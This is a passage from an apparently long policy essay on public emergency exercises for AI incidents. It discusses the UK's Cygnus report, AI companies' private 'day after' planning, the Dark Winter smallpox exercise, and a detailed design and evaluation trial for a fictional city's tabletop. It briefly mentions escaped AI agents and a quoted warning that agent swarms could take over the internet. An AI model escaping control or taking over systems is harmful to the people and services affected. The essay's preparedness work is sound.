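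Under these rules, the government would have published its Cygnus findings by 20 January 2017, three years and nine months earlier than it did. The action plan would have been due in April 2017. The government would have had to write the report faster, since Public Health England's introduction to it is dated July 2017.

The government agreed in January 2025 to hold regular exercises. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister promised a national one that autumn, with thousands of participants, and said the government would communicate its findings. In a progress update that June, the UK Government (2025) marked a neighbouring recommendation as closed, but not those on regular exercises and publication.

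The publication rule has a reasonable exception for national security, but officials could probably invoke it for almost any exercise about a cyberattack or an escaped AI agent. A government could adopt the rule in full and still keep all its AI exercises secret. To prevent this, the government would have to withhold only the dangerous details and publish the rest.

### AI companies rehearse the day after

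*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article from 9 October, reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through how the public and politicians would react to an AI catastrophe. The executives expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that would cut off banking, internet access or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

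An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company runs "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". The spokesperson added that the company does not treat the scenarios as inevitable and uses them to prepare for a variety of circumstances. The statement confirms that OpenAI holds something like tabletop exercises, but not that any of them concerned a political revolt. Anthropic declined to comment.

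According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives know that regulation can't pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. The article came out more than three weeks before the midterm elections, and the planners assume that Democrats will do well in them and then move quickly to shut down AI. They expect a shutdown to be difficult because so much of the economy depends on building AI infrastructure and because anyone can already download many open-weight models.

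This planning could help. Members of Congress who understand the technology would probably write better emergency laws, and executives who have thought about public anger may be more honest when it comes. But the account describes preparation for the political consequences of a catastrophe, and gives no details of rehearsals for stopping an agent or restoring the water supply. The companies may well rehearse these too, but outsiders can't tell, so they can't judge whether the preparation is meant to protect the public or to protect the companies from a public backlash.

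Senator Bernie Sanders reacted the same day, writing that "Big Tech oligarchs" were secretly preparing for a catastrophe and demanding that Congress pause advanced AI development, according to *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'* in Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for regulation. Ravi Mangla, press secretary of the Working Families Party, argued that if companies were planning for a catastrophe, the government should be regulating them to prevent one. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, acknowledged that large companies routinely plan this way but did not find that reassuring. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* included a skeptical view from Greg Notch, a security executive, who called a recent warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet "far-fetched".

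These reactions are evidence of political alarm, but they reveal little about how anxious ordinary readers became. The article gave Sanders a new argument for a pause he already wanted. The public was also wary before the article. In a June survey by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, cited by Common Dreams, 63 percent of Americans said they would rather ban AI outright than leave it unregulated.

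Still, the planning made news partly because it was private. The companies had said so little about it that critics could treat ordinary contingency work as a secret. Critics could also treat it as an admission that the companies expected the events they were planning for. A company that had announced its exercises and published what it fixed would have faced some of the same criticism, but it could have answered with more than a short statement to a reporter. The assumption about the midterms would have looked partisan either way.

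### Dark Winter

A host can also close an exercise to the public and publish a full account of it. On 22 and 23 June 2001, four American organisations, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies and CSIS, held a closed exercise called Dark Winter at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington. In the scenario, terrorists released smallpox in three states. Twelve current and former senior officials played the National Security Council and met three times to cover about two weeks of the epidemic. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. About 50 people with experience of biological weapons policy watched, and five journalists questioned the players at mock press conferences.

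In the scenario, the United States had 12 million doses of vaccine, and the players ran short. They argued about whether to close state borders, who controlled the National Guard and how to share the remaining doses. By the end, there were 16,000 cases in 25 states and 1,000 deaths, and the players had heard a worst-case projection of a million deaths within weeks.

The hosts made the script public, and several of them, along with players, testified at a House subcommittee hearing the next month. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly watched a video of the exercise in September 2001. Tara O'Toole, Michael Mair and Thomas Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins center published an account of the exercise in a medical journal in 2002.

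American smallpox policy then changed a great deal. In November 2001, the government ordered 155 million more doses of vaccine for $428 million, to have enough for everyone in the country. In December 2002, President George W. Bush announced that the armed forces would vaccinate about 500,000 troops and that health workers could volunteer for vaccination.

The claim that Dark Winter led to the stockpile is plausible, but the timing gives it little support. The government had ordered 40 million doses in 2000, before the exercise. The much larger order came after the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters that killed five people that autumn, and those events would have pushed any government towards buying vaccine. Dark Winter probably helped by making smallpox, which nobody had used in those attacks, seem as urgent as anthrax, and by giving officials a concrete shortage to fix. Without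 the attacks, the exercise might have led to little more than a hearing.

The vaccination campaign went less well. The government hoped about half a million health workers would volunteer in the first stage, but fewer than 40,000 did. A few people developed inflammation of the heart after vaccination, and many hospitals decided the vaccine wasn't worth the risk when the disease no longer existed in nature. A vivid exercise can help persuade leaders to support a measure that the people asked to carry it out don't want.

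Publication also exposed the scenario to criticism. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, well above the average in most historical outbreaks. With a lower figure, the epidemic would have grown far more slowly and 12 million doses might have done much to contain it. Outside scientists could make this objection because the hosts had published the assumption. Nobody outside government could have challenged the numbers in Cygnus when they might still have influenced planning.

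The hosts could give a frank account more easily than the British government could. They were private organisations, and most of the players had left office, so the account embarrassed no current minister. But most of the people who would have to handle a real attack got no practice.

### What a published account recovers

| Benefit | Secret exercise | Closed exercise with a published account |
|---|---|---|
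| Testing plans and legal authority | Yes, apart from assumptions about the public | Yes, and outsiders can correct the assumptions |
| Building relationships | Yes, among those invited | The same |
| Finding technical weaknesses | Only with tests on real systems | The same, if the host holds back dangerous details |
| Engaging leaders | Yes, while they stay in their jobs | The same, perhaps with a little less candour |
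| Teaching protective actions | No | Advice, but no practice |
| Letting outsiders check on fixes | No | Yes, if the host also reports later progress |
| Creating political support | Only among insiders | Some, particularly when a real event follows |

A closed exercise with a published account can provide six of the seven benefits, at least in part, but it can't give the public practice. This matters less for AI incidents than for earthquakes, because the public has few protective actions to practise and could practise those separately, as Californians do for earthquakes in the ShakeOut drill.

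The usefulness of a published account of a private exercise depends partly on what it contains. CISA published its list of participants and its advice but not how well anyone performed, so companies can use the advice but outsiders can't check the performance. RAND publishes the gaps its players found, but it has no authority to make agencies close them or report back. The after-action report on Crimson Contagion was detailed enough to be useful, but the full version came out after the COVID-19 pandemic had begun.

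Outsiders can also check whether some gaps have been closed much more easily than others. After Dark Winter, any member of Congress could ask how many doses the country had and compare the answer with 12 million. They would find it harder to judge whether Britain had acquired a "concept of operations" for a pandemic, which was Public Health England's first recommendation after Cygnus. An AI exercise could report that officials had working emergency contacts for four of the nine companies in the scenario, and anyone could ask for the new number a year later.

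The host also has to commit to publishing the results before it knows them. An agency that decides afterward can easily publish a success, but it will have good reasons, some of them sincere, to withhold a failure.

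## How to design and test a public AI exercise

Suppose the emergency manager of Port Ellis, a fictional American city of 300,000 people, wants to rehearse the city's response to an attack in front of an audience. In the scenario, criminals use AI agents to break into a payment processor and the water utility's control system, and for three days nobody can pay by card and the pumps don't run. The standard American handbook for planning such exercises is FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). It is mainly for responders and treats spectators as visitors who should stay out of the way, so the manager has to depart from it in several places.

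### Objective, host and money

FEMA has planners set their objectives before writing a scenario. Each objective should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In FEMA's example, city staff have to put out an alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of hearing about it.

Port Ellis needs one objective for the players and another for the audience. Within 30 minutes of learning that the pumps have stopped, the players should agree who decides where the water tankers go and draft one message to residents. Nobody sends the message in a tabletop, but an evaluator can time the drafting. The audience's objective is that three months later, viewers are more likely to have stored water at home than people who only read the same advice.

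Hosts often skip this step. Brian Donohue, a security researcher, told Hurley, a trade journalist, that many companies hold tabletops because they heard it was a good idea, and end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons". *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from 25 exercises with 743 participants, mostly students. Designers who relied on intuition tended to choose topics that interested them over topics that addressed the participants' gaps. The manager in Port Ellis would do better to start with the city's last burst water main and ask whom the utility couldn't reach that night.

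The city's emergency management office hosts the exercise because it would coordinate the real response and can follow up on the fixes. The city pays for everything and publishes the cost. The payment processor and an AI developer lend experts, but they don't contribute money or get to approve the script, because viewers could then reasonably see the exercise as marketing. The city schedules the exercise well away from any election.

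The manager may not get federal help. In February 2026, FEMA (2026) suspended all training division activities that did not directly support that summer's World Cup. Some FEMA grants also require paperwork about exercises, which takes about 31 hours per form, based on estimates in a June notice in the Federal Register (2026).

FEMA advises hosts to involve community representatives and people with disabilities throughout planning. Port Ellis also asks two likely opponents to read the script: a local businessman who thinks AI warnings are overblown, and a campaigner against a nearby data centre. They may notice wording that would offend people, as the word "hostile" did on the Jade Helm map.

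### How bad to make it

FEMA says a scenario should be plausible, realistic and challenging. A recent report makes the criminals in this scenario somewhat more plausible. *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of the Axios article about AI companies' private planning, mentions a campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which a hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. But stealing data is very different from stopping a city's card payments for three days, and the facilitator should tell the audience so.

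A closed simulation for insurers shows how large a scenario can get. RBC-Ukraine's *Глобальний кібертероризм наближається*, which relays a report in WIRED, describes a simulation in which hackers attack 5,000 American water utilities at once. By the second day, data centres have lost their cooling and thousands of hospitals have lost ventilation and air conditioning. Insurers need to think about losses on that scale. For the residents of one city, attacks on all the other utilities would mostly make the scenario more frightening, and in experiments very frightening messages have worked no better than moderately frightening ones.

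The Port Ellis scenario keeps the hospital's problem and limits the attack to one city. Three days is a real hardship, but stored water can last that long. On the third day, engineers restart the pumps by hand, so viewers see a recovery. The utility's own engineers have to believe they could do this, because a comforting but unachievable ending would be a kind of deception.

The insurers' players had too few specialists to help everyone. They first ranked clients by revenue, which proved useless in a national emergency. The Port Ellis players face a similar choice, with 12 tankers and requests from a hospital, a dialysis clinic, several care homes and a data centre. Residents may well have opinions about who should come first that officials haven't considered.

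In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) objects to the whole genre. He argues that the AI companies' planning repeats a pattern from 30 years of cybersecurity policy, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and journalists treat the scenario as evidence of the threat. The manager can't control the journalists, but she can avoid suggesting that catastrophe is inevitable or that the public will panic. The facilitator opens by explaining that the city invented the attack and doesn't know how likely a real one is. The injects include no panicking crowds, because disaster research gives little reason to expect them.

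The scenario begins on a Sunday evening with one odd entry in the utility's log, 12 hours before the pumps stop, so that players can practise noticing trouble.

### What stays private

FEMA advises hosts to keep journalists out of sensitive discussions during a tabletop and to avoid filming the play. Domestic Preparedness points out that players more readily admit what they don't know if the host promises not to blame them or attach their names to their answers, but a host can't promise that on a livestream.

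Port Ellis therefore holds two sessions. In the closed session, players learn of the attack only as it unfolds, and they work with the real pump controls, contact lists and contracts. Six weeks later, most of the players return to play a version with invented equipment in front of an audience. The facilitator tells viewers about the earlier session so they don't mistake practised answers for spontaneous ones.

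The format of the public session also helps players speak candidly. In FEMA's *Situation Manual* (2020), a template for tabletops, each part of the exercise opens with an update on events. Players then discuss it in groups, such as police or engineers, and a spokesperson for each group reports to the whole room. Port Ellis streams the updates and reports but not the group discussions. Viewers miss some of the arguments, but an engineer can ask a basic question without the public hearing it.

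The city has to announce the type of threat in advance, although FEMA recommends leaving it out of press releases, partly so that players can't prepare for it. Viewers need to know what they are about to see in order to decide whether to watch, and surprise seems to have made school drills more distressing. The announcement tells players little that is new, because they already met the threat in the closed session. The individual injects stay secret until the day of the exercise.

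### Notice, labels and live systems

FEMA recommends a public announcement before any exercise that people might see. Port Ellis announces its exercise four weeks ahead, a week ahead and again that morning, in all the main local languages. It separately warns emergency dispatchers, banks and neighbouring cities, because they will get the calls if somebody mistakes a clip for news.

FEMA also tells planners to mark documents and messages as exercise material. The Georgian invasion broadcast showed that an audience needs more than a label at the start. The words "EXERCISE: INVENTED EVENT" appear on every document page and across the middle of every video frame, where cropping them out would ruin the picture. A voice repeats them throughout each audio clip. A presenter reads the news bulletins from a desk, and the city makes no realistic footage of the attack. A web page lists all the official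 clips. Someone could still fabricate a video and claim it came from the exercise, but the city could point reporters to the list within minutes.

Nothing in the room connects to a system that can alert the public, so players write their alerts on paper. The AI tool that takes notes runs on an isolated computer and can't send messages, so an invented attack can't turn up in a real briefing. The soundtrack doesn't include the emergency alert tones because American rules forbid broadcasting them except in a few cases, such as real emergencies and authorised tests.

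Staff on duty that day don't take part in the exercise. FEMA advises hosts to plan for pausing or cancelling if a real emergency interferes. In Port Ellis, the facilitator would say "real emergency, exercise over" and replace the stream with a plain notice.

### What viewers learn to do

The exercise teaches viewers to store water, keep a little cash at home, and hang up on anyone who claims to be from their bank, then call back on the number printed on their card. The usual American advice is to store a gallon of water per person per day, or three gallons each for three days.

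The advice about cash has to include an amount. Port Ellis has about 120,000 households. If each withdrew $60, the banks would need $7.2 million, which they could arrange with a few weeks' notice, but at $1,000 each they would need $120 million. The city agrees the wording with local banks and gives the advice in its first announcement, so that people don't all go to the cash machine on the evening of the exercise.

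The CDC teaches officials six principles for communicating in a crisis: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. The CDC wrote them for real emergencies, and speed matters less in a rehearsal unless a misleading clip is spreading. To promote action, the exercise should teach the three actions during the scenario, when viewers can see why they would help, rather than in a list at the end. Being credible includes admitting that stored water won't stop the attackers.

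Some residents can't follow the advice. A person in a wheelchair on the ninth floor may be unable to carry water upstairs, and a family with no savings may have no cash to set aside. During the exercise, the city should explain how it would reach them. If it can't, it should add that gap to the list of things to fix.

### Questions and debrief

FEMA suggests that someone such as a press officer answer observers' questions at an ordinary exercise, so that observers don't interrupt the players. Port Ellis wants the questions to affect play, so it sets aside 15 minutes for them after each part. Viewers send their questions to a moderator, who combines the duplicates. The city reserves half of that time for 24 residents chosen by lottery, because otherwise the most motivated people would ask all the questions. A resident without a car might point out that she can't collect water from a stadium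 five miles away, and the players would have to change their plan.

Someone will ask why governments allow companies to build AI that can do this. It's a fair question, but it is about policy, so an elected councillor answers it instead of the duty engineer, and the moderator invites a critic to reply. When players can't answer a practical question, they can say so, and the city adds it to its list of unanswered questions.

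Afterwards, the players hold a private "hotwash", the planners' term for an immediate discussion of what went well and badly. Meanwhile, other staff go through the scenario with the audience, explain which parts were invented and which gaps are real, and ask everyone to pick one action to take that evening. They also give out the number of a support line.

The debrief should get at least 45 minutes. Participants in the exercises that Vykopal and colleagues ran consistently wanted more time to debrief than the schedule allowed, and often left without a concrete next step. This evidence comes from feedback forms and discussions among eight instructors, so it doesn't show how much a longer debrief would have taught participants.

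### The published list of fixes

FEMA recommends a meeting after the exercise at which the organisations agree on each fix, who is responsible for it and a deadline. They should then report on each fix until it is complete. FEMA's example of a good fix is weaker than this advice. In the example, a fictional city finds that its agencies are confused about their roles in a chemical spill, so it promises to hold a seminar, with deadlines for planning it and for deciding whom to invite. The city could meet both deadlines without resolving the confusion.

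Port Ellis avoids this by adding a check that an outsider could make.

| Gap | Fix | Owner | Deadline | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows who assigns the water tankers | A one-page rule, signed by all the agencies | City manager | 30 days | The city publishes the rule |
| The payment processor's night number doesn't work | A working number and a backup | Emergency manager | 14 days | Someone answers a monthly test call |
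| Staff have never run two of the five pumping stations by hand | Training and a trial at each station | Utility's operations director | 90 days | An outside engineer watches each station run for an hour |
| Residents without cars can't collect water | A delivery plan | Head of social services | 60 days | Volunteers deliver to 50 homes in a test |

The published version gives each owner's name and job, and a successor takes over if the owner leaves. The city publishes the list within three months and updates it every quarter. It leaves out details that would help an attacker, such as which two stations are affected, but reports how many remain unfixed.

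### A trial with three groups

The list shows whether the city improved, but not how the exercise affected viewers. To find out, researchers at a university that receives no other money from the project could randomly divide several thousand adults into three groups. One group would watch a recording of the exercise, another would read a factual briefing about the same risk, and the third would do neither. The briefing has to contain the same three pieces of advice as the recording. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether a difference came from the advice or from watching people act out a disaster.

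The participants should live in a similar city in another state. In Port Ellis, publicity would reach all three groups, as it seems to have done before *The Day After*, and shrink the differences between them. But people elsewhere have less reason to be reassured or angry about Port Ellis's officials. Surveying Port Ellis residents before and after the exercise could partly make up for this, although it couldn't separate the effect of the exercise from that of other news.

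The researchers measure five things straight afterwards and again after three months:

- anxiety, on a standard questionnaire;
- knowledge, such as which office runs the response to a water outage;
- efficacy, for each of the three actions;
- trust, including whether they would follow an official notice about water;
- actions, which can only be intentions on the first day.

After three months, the researchers ask participants how many gallons they have stored and ask a random sample of them for a photograph, because people tend to exaggerate their good behaviour. All participants know in advance that they may see an invented disaster, and they can stop at any time.

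Comparing the exercise group with two other groups on five measures at two dates takes 20 tests. If the exercise had no effect, about one of these would still look significant at the usual 5 percent level. The researchers therefore choose two main outcomes before they start, stored water and anxiety after three months, and treat the rest as supporting evidence.

### How many people it needs

For a measure such as an anxiety score, the number of people needed in each group is

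n per group = 2(z for significance + z for power)² / d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. Power is the chance that the trial will detect a difference of that size if it exists. The z for significance is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the z for power is 0.84 for 80 percent power. Detecting a difference of 0.2 therefore takes 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2², or about 392 people per group. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 per group, because halving the difference quadruples the required sample.

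Detecting the smaller difference is worth the money because a city might show the exercise to 100,000 people. An average effect of 0.1 would matter little to one person but could matter across that many. The larger sample also suits the yes-or-no question about stored water. If 20 percent of those who read the briefing store water, the trial needs about 1,090 people per group to detect a rate of 25 percent among those who watched the exercise.

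Some people will drop out before the three months are over. If a quarter do, the researchers will have to recruit about 2,100 per group, or 6,300 altogether, to finish with 1,570 in each. Extra recruits make up the numbers but don't correct the bias if the most upset people leave. Suppose 10 percent of the viewers who stay report serious distress. The true figure could be anywhere from 7.5 percent, if none of the missing quarter were distressed, to 32.5 percent, if all of them were. Paying people to complete the last survey, and phoning those who don't, is probably a better use of money than recruiting another thousand.

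Others will stay in the trial but never watch the recording. The researchers should still count them in the exercise group, because people willing to watch a simulated disaster may be calmer to begin with. Counting them makes the measured effect smaller. If 30 percent don't watch, an effect of 0.1 among those who do becomes 0.07 for the whole group, and the trial needs about twice as many people to detect it.

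### Backlash and other effects the trial would miss

Even a trial of this size can't rule out rare harm. If none of the 1,570 viewers has a severe reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2 percent, or around 1,900 people in an audience of a million.

Backlash is even harder to detect, because it takes more than private reactions. It usually needs someone to organise it and something to organise around, such as an embarrassing clip or a governor's order. People who watch alone at home for a university study are unlikely to provide either. The trial could also end too early to detect a backlash, since a coincidence like the one that made Event 201 notorious could happen to Port Ellis two years later.

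For at least a year, the city should also watch for backlash by tracking false claims about the exercise, calls to emergency lines, unusual cash withdrawals and threats against staff. It should prepare a short statement, with a link to the list of fixes, to use if a real attack resembles the scenario. The statement will be much more convincing if the city has completed the fixes.

The trial also can't show whether an audience makes officials fix things faster. That would require randomising cities. For example, 50 cities could hold the same closed exercise, and a randomly chosen half could then repeat it in public. By the same formula, a study with 25 cities per group could detect only a large difference, of about 0.8 standard deviations, in the number of fixes completed within a year.

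### Deciding before the results arrive

Port Ellis publishes its criteria for success with the trial plan, before anyone watches the recording, because a city that sets its criteria after seeing the results will probably choose ones the exercise has met. The thresholds below are judgements about what results would justify the exercise, and another city could reasonably choose different ones.

| Result | Counts for repeating | Counts against repeating |
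|---|---|---|
| Stored water after three months | At least 5 percentage points more viewers than briefing readers, with a confidence interval above zero | A confidence interval that rules out a 5-point gain |
| Anxiety after three months, compared with the group that got neither | A confidence interval that rules out a rise of 0.2 standard deviations | An average rise of 0.2 or more |
| Willingness to follow an official water notice | No fall, or a small one | A fall of 0.2 standard deviations or more |
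| Fixes completed by their deadlines | At least 80 percent | Less than half |

To meet the anxiety criterion, the trial must provide good evidence that any lasting rise is small. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a trial with few participants could easily miss real harm. With 1,570 people per group, the confidence interval extends about 0.07 standard deviations either side of the estimate. A measured rise of 0.05 would then be good evidence that the true rise was below 0.2, which is about two points on the 20-to-80 anxiety scale if scores have a standard deviation of ten. Anxiety on the day counts against the exercise only if it lasts, because a disaster scenario can be expected to worry some people for an afternoon.

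The table includes a question about willingness to follow a notice instead of general trust because trust could fall for good reason. A resident who learns that staff have never run two pumping stations by hand should trust the utility a little less. That is a problem for the city to fix, but lower trust becomes dangerous only if she ignores the utility's notice to boil her water.

The results may also conflict. If viewers store more water but are still more anxious after three months, Port Ellis won't repeat the public session without changing the scenario and testing it again, because it decided in advance to give anxiety more weight. If the briefing works as well as the exercise, the city will send everyone the briefing, which is far cheaper, and rehearse in private. If the results fall between the two columns, it will keep publishing its list of fixes but won't pay for another public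 session until a larger trial resolves the question. If the city has completed fewer than half of its fixes on time, it will finish them before holding another exercise of any kind.
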